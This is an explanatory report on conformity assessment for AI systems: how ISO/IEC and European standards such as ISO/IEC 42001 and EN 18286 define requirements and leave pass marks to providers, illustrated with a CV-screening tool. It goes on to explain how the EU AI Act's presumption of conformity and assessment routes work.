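# Conformity assessment of AI systems: what standards, audits and certificates show about performance

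## What does it mean for an AI system to conform to a standard?

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, usually those of a published standard. Regulators and buyers have long relied on it for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and standards bodies are now extending it to artificial intelligence. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool or a bank buying a fraud detector usually cannot examine the software, so it looks for a certificate, a test report or a signed declaration. How much such a document shows about the system's performance depends on what was checked.

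### Standards, requirements and objects

A standard is a published document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements, test methods or guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the international standards on AI. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose Joint Technical Committee 21 drafts Europe's AI standards. National delegations work out the text, and national standards bodies vote on it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

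Drafters of standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). A company that ignores every "should" in a standard can therefore still conform to it.

ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), the standard that supplies the basic vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms. An assessor therefore has no ground for failing a speech recogniser that performs badly on regional accents if no stated requirement covers them. ISO/IEC 17000 does not define "conformity" itself, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for AI providers, defines it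 as "fulfilment of a requirement".

ISO/IEC call the thing being assessed the object. It can be a product, process, service, design, set of data, person, organisation or claim. An AI company could therefore seek an assessment of its chatbot, the way its engineers build chatbots, its training data, or a single claim in its advertising. A reader can't tell from the phrase "certified AI" which of these was assessed.

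Even when the object being assessed is the AI system, assessors do not yet have an agreed way to describe it. A description might cover only the trained model, or also its data, the surrounding software and the employee who approves its outputs. In a proposal for a new standard, numbered 26741, ISO/IEC note that descriptions vary in structure, terminology and level of detail, which makes it harder to compare different assessors' results. The standard would provide a common framework for describing the system's boundaries, intended purpose and operating context. ISO/IEC (2026) still listed it as a proposal in July 2026.

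### Three kinds of standard

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286, the finished version of the European draft, is closely related. The European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, as UL 4600 does for the safety of self-driving vehicles. A test-method standard specifies how to measure a property, and may also set a result that the product must reach. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure how well machine-learning systems classify things.

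The word "performance" can blur the difference between a quality management system and an AI system, because CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 defines it separately for each. For the quality management system, performance is a "measurable result", which can relate to activities and processes as well as products. For an AI system, it is the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A company could therefore report excellent performance for its management system, with every review held on time and every complaint answered within a week, while its AI system made many mistakes.

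Standards writers disagree about how much weight a management certificate should carry. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of ISO/IEC 42007, is a guide for people who design assessment schemes for AI, and its drafting notes record the disagreement. Some contributors favoured "joint certification", in which one certificate covers the AI system as a product and another covers the management system of the organisation behind it. Others thought the label would confuse buyers, since many product schemes already include some review of the management system. A third group wanted no reliance on management requirements at all. They pointed out that an organisation with a management system sets its own objectives and carries out its own risk assessment, and that both may fall short of what other people would accept.

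That objection is serious, but certifying only the product has a weakness too. Developers update models often, and the data a model receives in use drift over time, so the version a laboratory tested may soon be out of date. The buyer then depends on the developer's processes for deciding what to retest. Certifiers have not settled the matter. ISO/IEC (2026) put a full draft of 42007 out for public comment until 3 November 2026.

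### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product or organisation, or hires a consultant to do so under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object. This is typically a buyer checking a supplier, but ISO/IEC also include consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

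Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outside stakeholders and the public tend not to see internal AI audits as credible or independent. Organisations carry out these audits in different ways and rarely publish what they find. Internal audits can still be useful, since the people who built a system usually have the fullest access to its code and data, but readers have to take more of the result on trust.

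Assessors of every kind can choose among several activities, and three of them are easy to run together.

- **Testing** means determining a characteristic of the object by following a procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment* offers the blood test as an everyday case. The output can be a bare number, with no verdict attached.
- **An audit** is a process of gathering information and judging objectively how far the object fulfils requirements that were on the table before the audit began. Auditors may draw on test results, but much of their evidence can consist of documents, records and interviews.
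- **Certification** is the statement at the end. An independent body reviews the evidence, decides whether it demonstrates fulfilment, and issues a certificate with a stated scope. When the provider makes the statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration.

According to ISO/IEC, the assurance in a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee. The certifier repeats some of the checks at intervals to keep a certificate valid, a process called surveillance.

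Writers on AI often use "audit" more loosely. Verma and colleagues apply the word to an investigation by ProPublica, an American newsroom, of COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found racial bias, but its journalists chose their own measures of fairness and did not check the program against a standard its maker had agreed to meet. Such an investigation can expose harm that no requirement covers, but it cannot show whether a program conforms, because it does not test against requirements set in advance.

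A certificate means little if the certifier is incompetent, so accreditation bodies assess whether a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in the particular work it offers. These accreditation bodies include UKAS in the UK, the Raad voor Accreditatie in the Netherlands and ANAB in North America. All three have accredited BSI, a British certification body, to certify AI management systems, as BSI (2026) announced in March. BSI audits client companies and issues their certificates. ISO's name appears on many of these certificates, but ISO issues none itself and leaves certification to outside bodies. It also points out that accreditation is not compulsory and that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one.

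The accreditation bodies at the top of the chain evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the arrangement under which they recognise each other's work across borders. It replaced two older organisations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Regional groups still organise the peer evaluations.

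The standard that applies to an assessment body depends on the type of assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/TR 17894* (2024), a technical report on assessing AI, pairs management system certification with ISO/IEC 17021-1, product certification with ISO/IEC 17065 and testing with ISO/IEC 17025. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, and UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* lists it among the standards behind its accreditation. Accreditation to certify management systems therefore does not show that a body can measure a model's error rate, which is a laboratory skill that requires separate accreditation.

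### Verification, validation and benchmarks

Engineers separate two questions that a layperson would probably ask as one. Verification asks whether a thing meets its specification. Validation asks whether the specification is adequate for the purpose. CEN-CENELEC illustrate validation with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which somebody may also validate for measuring nitrogen in human blood serum. Until that happens, a technician can follow the water procedure faultlessly on a blood sample and still have no reason to trust the reading. (Machine-learning developers also speak of "validation data", meaning examples that they hold back while tuning a model. That is a separate idea.)

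An AI system is validated for its intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore decides what the system is validated for, and a narrow purpose makes validation easier but excludes more of the uses that customers may have in mind.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing systems. Developers often publish benchmark scores, but two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. For example, one developer may have allowed its model a single attempt at each question, while another kept the best of ten. A standard can make scores comparable by specifying the data, the procedure, the measure and the contents of the report, so that independent laboratories get similar results.

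Conformity is harder to test for an AI system than for the strength of a steel bar, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring stable measurements rather than identical outputs. Laboratories would vary the test conditions in a controlled way, then report confidence intervals and how much the results varied between runs and between hardware set-ups. That would make scores comparable, but not necessarily relevant. Bisconti and Galisai say that current benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching, and that a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A measurement method also has no pass mark unless somebody sets one.

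### An example: screening CVs

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable for interview. An accredited body has certified the company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. An independent laboratory has measured the tool's accuracy by a standard method. An employer uses the tool to fill warehouse jobs, and nobody has assessed that use.

The certificate is evidence about the company. Auditors looked at a sample of its work, within a stated scope, and concluded that it manages AI as the standard requires. The accreditation is a reason to think the auditors were competent. Neither document contains an error rate for the tool, and a well-run process could produce a mediocre tool, particularly if the company set itself modest objectives.

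The laboratory's result does concern the tool itself. Suppose the test used 2,000 CVs that experienced recruiters had already sorted into 200 suitable and 1,800 unsuitable. The tool marked 160 as suitable, 90 of them correctly, and correctly rejected 1,730 of the unsuitable ones. That makes 1,820 correct decisions out of 2,000, or 91% accuracy, and another laboratory could repeat the test and get a similar figure. But the tool missed 110 of the 200 suitable candidates, and a program that rejected everyone would have scored 90%. A good test method would require the laboratory to report the missed candidates too, but someone would still have to decide how many misses are too many.

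The test compared the tool with recruiters' opinions, so the test's validity depends on how good those opinions were. If the recruiters were poor judges of who would do the job well, or favoured people like themselves, a tool that agreed with them perfectly would get a perfect score despite having the same fault.

There is no evidence either way about the employer's use. The laboratory's CVs may have come from office workers, while people applying for warehouse jobs may send half a page written in a second language. How the employer uses the marks also matters. If its staff interview only the applicants the tool rates as suitable, they will never meet the ones it wrongly rejected and will have no chance to notice the mistake. The tool might work well there, but a rejected applicant who asked for proof would get only a certificate about the company and the results of a test on other people's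 CVs.

The company can truthfully advertise a certified management system and an independently tested product. When someone has shown that an AI system or its maker meets every stated requirement, how much have we learned about how well the system will work in practice, for the people who rely on it and the people it judges?

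## What do AI standards require, and who sets the pass mark?

A finding of conformity is more informative when the requirements are more demanding. How demanding a test is depends largely on its pass mark, the numerical limit or rule that a result must meet, which standards call an acceptance criterion. In the main European and international standards on managing AI, committees describe in words what a pass mark must achieve, and the organisation under assessment chooses the mark.

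### EN 18286 and its definition of quality

EN 18286 is the European standard on quality management for AI providers. Its openly available text is CEN-CENELEC's draft of October 2025. National standards bodies collected comments on the draft until 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Estonian standards body lists the finished standard as valid from 3 August 2026 (EVS, 2026).

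Summaries of the 2026 edition suggest that its outline has changed little from the draft's. According to the scope EVS gives, the standard is "primarily intended" for providers of high-risk systems, whereas the draft's scope covered AI providers in general. High-risk systems are those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or rights, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists examples including hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The new scope also drops the word "improvement", although BSI's *BS EN 18286* (2026) still lists improving the management system as a topic. None of these summaries reproduces the clauses on testing, so the final wording of those clauses may differ from the draft's.

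The draft defines quality in an unusual way, as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) summarises the definition in ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard behind the widely used ISO 9001, as the degree to which a thing's inherent characteristics fulfil the requirements of customers and other interested parties. CEN-CENELEC removed the idea of degree and limited the requirements to regulatory ones. In a note, it contrasts this with ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations.

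An employer who buys the CV-screening tool may expect it to find most of the good candidates. Under ISO 9001 that expectation is part of quality, but under the draft of EN 18286 it counts only as far as the law requires it. Naderi and colleagues, who work for the certifier BSI, see this as a benefit for affected people, because the legal requirements protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

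The definition works badly for providers outside the high-risk category, since the AI Act gives them few requirements to fulfil. Naderi and colleagues went through the standard clause by clause for such a provider. They judged that an assessor could fully check about 47% of it and another 37% after reinterpreting it, while the remaining 16% or so would lose its content. They warn that certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement" unless the provider declares what it is measuring itself against. The warning is more credible because BSI sells certification.

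### From legal requirement to test result

Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, the provider first states the system's intended purpose, then translates the law into system requirements, meaning explicit features that engineers can design for. These must cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency, human oversight, data governance and record-keeping, along with any safeguards the provider's risk analysis called for. The requirements must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to verify or validate. Before the system goes on the market, the provider reviews them and confirms, among other things, that the system can meet them.

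For the CV tool, the provider might require the system to find at least 80% of suitable applicants, or to classify at least 90% of CVs correctly. Both requirements are clear and testable, and the draft does not state which to prefer.

The provider then verifies the system by testing it against its specifications. The test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, so a provider need not use a number. A panel of experienced recruiters approving a sample of the tool's decisions might be enough, if an outsider could check the panel's verdict. The plans must also suit the intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse that the provider has identified, and set out the test conditions so that somebody else can reproduce the test.

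Validation, the check that the system can do its intended job, must take place during and after development, and the provider decides how often. Validation plans also need limits, but here the draft allows "other suitable measures" without requiring them to be verifiable, which may be a drafting slip.

The choice of pass mark can decide whether a system passes. The CV tool was 91% accurate in the laboratory, so it passes if the pass mark is 90% accuracy, but it fails if the pass mark is finding 80% of suitable applicants, because it found only 45%. A provider that has seen early results will know which pass mark its tool is more likely to meet.

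The people whom a system judges could have a say in this. An annex to the draft suggests consulting them and lists "defining risk acceptability criteria" as one possible aim. In an example close to the CV tool, the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage workers. But the clause this example illustrates uses "should", so a provider can skip the consultation and still conform.

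### Data, suppliers and monitoring

The clauses on data, suppliers and monitoring follow the same pattern. CEN-CENELEC require the provider to have procedures for everything it does with data in preparing a system for the market, and name nine operations, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention. The provider must also define a process for setting its data requirements. The clause sets no minimum number of examples and no maximum share of wrong labels. Two companion drafts, on dataset quality and on bias, are to supply the technical detail. An auditor who applied this clause alone to the CV tool could confirm that the company had a labelling procedure, but not that its recruiters had labelled the CVs well.

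Many providers build on another company's model or data. The draft holds providers responsible for these, and for bought-in services such as annotation and testing. A provider must write down its criteria for choosing suppliers, including their record of reliability, then monitor them and decide how to check what they deliver. The draft only recommends, with a "should", that the provider tell suppliers what the requirements are. The supplied components must also stay under the control of the provider's quality management system. A small company that rents a language model from a large developer may struggle with that, since it can test the model's answers but usually can't inspect its training data.

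Monitoring starts when the system enters the market or goes into service and lasts until nobody uses it any more. The provider collects information about performance, complaints and incidents, along with feedback from affected people. It also sets its own quality objectives and, where applicable, defines what counts as a breach of them, which could be a single event, a cluster of events, a gradual decline or a reading outside some tolerance. If the provider can't detect problems without the deployer's help, and the risk calls for it, the provider has to put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. With the CV tool, for example, only the employer can find out how well the people it hired do the job.

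### How much risk is acceptable

A sensible test limit depends on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which a separate European standard, EN 18228, is to address. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), treats risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Its scope requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The German standards body DIN's project page, *AI Risk Management* (2026), has the same wording and lists a German and English version of the draft for October 2026.

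The draft specifies how providers set their criteria. Management adopts a policy for establishing them. The provider then follows one process for each risk that remains after safeguards and another for the overall remaining risk. It identifies hazards, estimates the risks, compares them with its criteria and reduces those that are too high. One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another the objective evidence behind the criteria. The provider must also consider the generally acknowledged state of the art when deciding whether the system is suitable for the market.

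If a criterion must be "objective", a provider can't rely on a mere feeling that its product is safe enough, but it can still set a lax limit. Wrongly rejecting no more than one in three suitable applicants is as objective a criterion as wrongly rejecting no more than one in thirty.

This freedom comes from the law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it leaves part of the assessment of the concrete risk to the provider or deployer, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A new standard on risk management in medical laboratories also specifies no acceptable levels, according to EVS's *Teataja 2026 0504* (2026). But laboratories have long experience of what goes wrong with blood tests, while the provider of a new kind of AI system may have very little experience to draw on.

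Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use a different criterion, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers particular safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and do not express risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. The thresholds are still limits that each developer can choose for itself.

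### ISO/IEC 42001 and the choice of controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that provides or uses AI, in any country. ISO/IEC (2023) gave it the structure that other management system standards share, with the requirements in clauses 4 to 10:

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify relevant issues and interested parties, and set the scope of the management system |
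| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned processes and assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure, audit internally and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to conform and keep improving |

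Clause 6 comes closest to setting a pass mark. The organisation must establish criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, then compare its assessed risks with them. The assessment process must be designed to give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. Designated managers approve the remaining risk. As in the European drafts, the organisation chooses what level of risk is acceptable.

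An organisation can also choose its safeguards, which ISO/IEC call controls, meaning measures that maintain or modify a risk. It first decides how to treat its risks and which controls it needs, then checks its selection against the reference list in Annex A to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. It can leave out a listed control if its own risk assessment shows no need for it, and it can add controls of its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which records the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

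An organisation that adopts control A.5 must do an impact assessment, but the control does not list the kinds of risk to look for, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out. The maker of the CV tool could therefore carry out a thorough-looking assessment and never consider applicants who write in a second language. A buyer would learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, but the organisation only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

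European drafters could not copy this arrangement because, Smith reports, they were not allowed to let a provider make arbitrary decisions such as selecting from a list of controls. He adds that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 has since become a European standard too, according to the Slovenian standards body (SIST, 2026), but EN 18286 is the one written for the Act. The drafters also wanted evidence for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 concentrates on the organisation. A provider following EN 18286 can't skip validation even if its own risk assessment finds it unnecessary, but it can still choose how good the validation results must be.

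### Why committees avoid numbers

EN 18286 has to work for makers of software that screens CVs and makers of software that controls power grids. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

Even within one sector, the risk depends on the setting in which a model is used. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. The prediction has little direct effect, so the risk depends on how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change in response, and whether staff start to ignore warnings after false alarms. Two factories could therefore run the same model with the same error rate and face quite different risks.

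Some properties have no agreed measure on which to set a numerical threshold. Bias and the potential for manipulation vary with context, so Bisconti and Galisai recommend testing them in scenarios rather than with a single score. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) also finds a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds, error rates and trade-offs.

More research would help with the measures, but it may not settle the trade-offs. If the developer makes the CV tool more lenient, it will find more of the suitable applicants but also let through more unsuitable ones, and the employer will have to pay staff to interview them. Applicants would probably prefer the lenient version and many employers the strict one. Researchers can measure how much each group stands to gain or lose, but those measurements can't establish whose interests should count for more, and a standards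 committee has no obvious mandate to decide that either. If the standard doesn't set a pass mark, the provider makes the choice and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Committees and lawmakers set numerical limits when they can agree on what to count. The only ones in CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 are deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities: two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten days after a death and 15 days in other cases. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, above which general-purpose models face additional duties. Days and operations are fairly easy to count, but a buyer can't learn from either figure how often a system makes mistakes.

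A European standard for concrete is stricter. iTeh Standards' *EN 206-2* (2026) describes its three methods for judging whether compressive strength conforms. The first has rules for groups of consecutive results when production starts, the second applies statistics to continuous production and requires a minimum number of results, and the third uses control charts. There are also rules for what to do after a bad result. A producer can choose among these methods but cannot set its own test. A common test is somewhat easier to set for concrete than for AI, because strength means much the same thing in a school as in a car park, whereas accuracy at reading CVs may not carry over from one kind of job to another.

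### Leaving the thresholds to sector standards

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards specify the methods, the processes and the form of the evidence, and that sector standards, which they call profiles, add the thresholds. A profile for medical triage could use the general robustness tests and require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears). It would state how common the illness is assumed to be, and it could require the system's confidence estimates to stay reliable across demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

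Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that, under the proposal, the authority responsible for hospitals and the one responsible for digital technology might each assume that the other had checked a safeguard. They recommend training assessors in both layers and making the authorities cooperate.

It is also unclear how soon many profiles will exist. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. The paper found limited evidence of sector-specific work on robustness and recommends clear requirements that still let providers select relevant tests, metrics and thresholds. Standards bodies are preparing more specific documents on evaluating computer vision and language processing, but these are organised by task, not by use. A computer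 vision standard could specify how to measure missed detections, but systems that detect tumours and systems that detect parking spaces would still need different limits.

Meanwhile, providers can choose their own technical solutions. CEN-CENELEC's draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and uses a solution it developed in-house or one that an industry body recommends. The company must justify its choice and document objective evidence that it meets the legal requirement.

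### Is a standard without a pass mark empty?

A sceptic may question what a standard adds if the provider chooses the limit, since a provider that also runs the test and judges the result could get almost any product through. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) objects that no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or specified how to verify technically that a system meets such a threshold. It also cites Ebers's complaint that providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves, without independent technical scrutiny.

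The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to put its limits in a documented test plan, validate the system according to that plan and keep written evidence of the results. The provider must also describe the test conditions so that others can repeat the test, and keep a technical file detailed enough to demonstrate compliance to auditors and authorities. These requirements make it harder for a company that committed itself to finding 80% of suitable applicants to quietly call 45% a success. Without the standard, the company might never have written down a limit.

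An assessor also has some grounds to challenge the limit itself, because CEN-CENELEC require system requirements to be complete and test plans to suit the intended purpose. A limit of 90% accuracy arguably does not suit the CV tool, since a program that rejected everyone would reach it. If the provider's own risk analysis lists overlooked candidates as a hazard, the assessor can ask which test covers that hazard.

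A threshold set by the standards committee would not always be an improvement. If the committee guessed badly, providers would build to the wrong target and could cite the standard in their defence. Where nobody yet knows a sensible threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require a staged release, in which the provider gradually makes the system available to more users and watches for early signs of harm.

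Requiring providers to commit to a limit is useful mainly against those with no limit or an absurd one. It does much less about limits that are merely low. Suppose one provider commits to finding 60% of suitable applicants, a competitor commits to 85%, and each documents a plausible reason. Both could conform to the draft, and their certificates could look identical. The different limits would appear in their test plans, which the draft does not require them to show to a buyer or a rejected applicant.

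## What does EU law presume when a provider follows a standard?

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

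Of the two makers of CV tools, one committed to finding 60% of suitable applicants and the other 85%. Both could claim the presumption for their quality management, but not for the accuracy of their tools, because the Commission has not yet cited a standard on accuracy.

### The high-risk category and its requirements

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if the EU product laws listed in Annex I require a third-party assessment of that product. It can also be high-risk because of its use. The uses listed in Annex III include biometric identification, education, hiring (which covers the CV tool), credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts.

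Providers have some say in whether their systems are classified as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose. For the uses in Annex III, a provider may conclude, under certain conditions, that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities can ask to see its reasoning.

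A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and its provider must run the quality management system described in Article 17.

| Article | What the law requires | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Looking for ways the tool could harm applicants, and reducing those risks |
| 10 | Suitable data for training and testing, with checks for bias | Including CVs from the kinds of people who will apply |
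| 11 | Technical documentation | A file on how the company built and tested the tool |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Records that help somebody trace a mistake |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Instructions on how accurate the tool is and when it is unreliable |
| 14 | Human oversight | A recruiter who can understand a mark and overrule it |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Coping with odd layouts, and with applicants who hide text to fool the tool |
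| 17 | A documented quality management system | Written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring |

Article 15 sets no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, but it requires the provider to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the relevant accuracy metrics, in the instructions for use. An employer should therefore see a number, although the company might argue that the relevant figure is the 91% of decisions its tool got right rather than the 45% of suitable applicants it found.

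### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have often limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. Its questions and answers on AI standards list the ten areas it asked them to cover: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

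Experts in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) then write the drafts. Anyone who wants to join them applies through a national standards body. Commission officials attend the meetings to explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't vote or draft. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment. CEN and CENELEC's members then normally hold a formal vote, and ratification follows.

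The Commission reviews a finished standard before deciding whether to cite it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials held a trial review of all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission plans to use the same checklist for the final reviews. Under its criteria, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

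EN 18286 does not fit these criteria well. It covers how a company works, as a standard for Article 17 must, and its draft let each provider choose its own test limits. The Commission still cited the standard. The final text may be stricter than the draft, or the Commission may not consider a limit arbitrary if the provider has justified it.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. Each cited standard has an annex showing which of the standard's clauses cover which legal requirements. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so a provider has reason to read the annex before relying on the standard.

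According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. A provider that does not follow the standard can still comply with the law, but it has to show that its own methods are good enough. Codes of practice, including the one for general-purpose models, give no such presumption.

### Late standards and later deadlines

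CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's first request. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

As a fallback, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a cited standard. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write such specifications. It preferred to consider issuing guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

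EN 18286 was the first of these standards to appear, though sources disagree on when it was published. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 and lists 4 August as the publication date. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* puts the adoption on 12 July. The standard was already out by 24 July, the date of BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The disagreement matters little in law, because the standard did not gain a presumption of conformity on any of these dates.

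The presumption began on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites EN 18286. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es reported. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date the standard itself entered into force, but the standard had already been published by August. A company that adopted it in August had no presumption until October, when it gained one even if it had changed nothing.

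The other standards that the Commission requested, including EN 18228 on risk management, are still in preparation.

These delays led the European Parliament and Council to postpone the high-risk requirements. The date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council said that the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if some standards are still missing.

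A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a particular type and model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool that a company first sells to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unassessed, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 would need an assessment. The exemption may not last long for AI companies that often retrain or redesign their products, but it gives them a reason to delay major improvements.

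In December 2026, a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with one duty, the Article 17 requirement to have a quality management system. That duty does not apply until December 2027, and small and medium-sized companies will be able to meet it in a simplified way. No cited standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements on accuracy, robustness, data or human oversight.

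EN 18286 touches on some of these subjects. An authority may presume from it that a company has a proper procedure for testing its CV tool, but that presumption gives the authority no reason to presume that the tool is accurate.

### Internal control or a notified body

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Article 43 sets out two main routes.

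Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to examine it before it gets the CE marking, which manufacturers put on many products sold in Europe. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the marking.

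Under the other route, the provider applies to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

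The maker of the CV tool would use internal control, as would providers of almost everything else in Annex III, even without harmonised standards. In December 2027, a company could assess its own hiring tool even if no standard on accuracy had been cited, but it would have no presumption of conformity to rely on if an authority questioned the result.

However, providers of the biometric systems in Annex III, such as facial recognition systems, can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system. A provider must go to a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part. The market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, replaces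 the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

Following EN 18286 alone does not allow a face recognition company to assess its own system, because the standard covers the company's quality management and not the requirements for the system. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, newly launched biometric systems in Annex III will need an outside assessment. Once the Commission cites those standards, the same companies can assess their own systems. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce independent checking of the systems for which legislators were most cautious about self-assessment.

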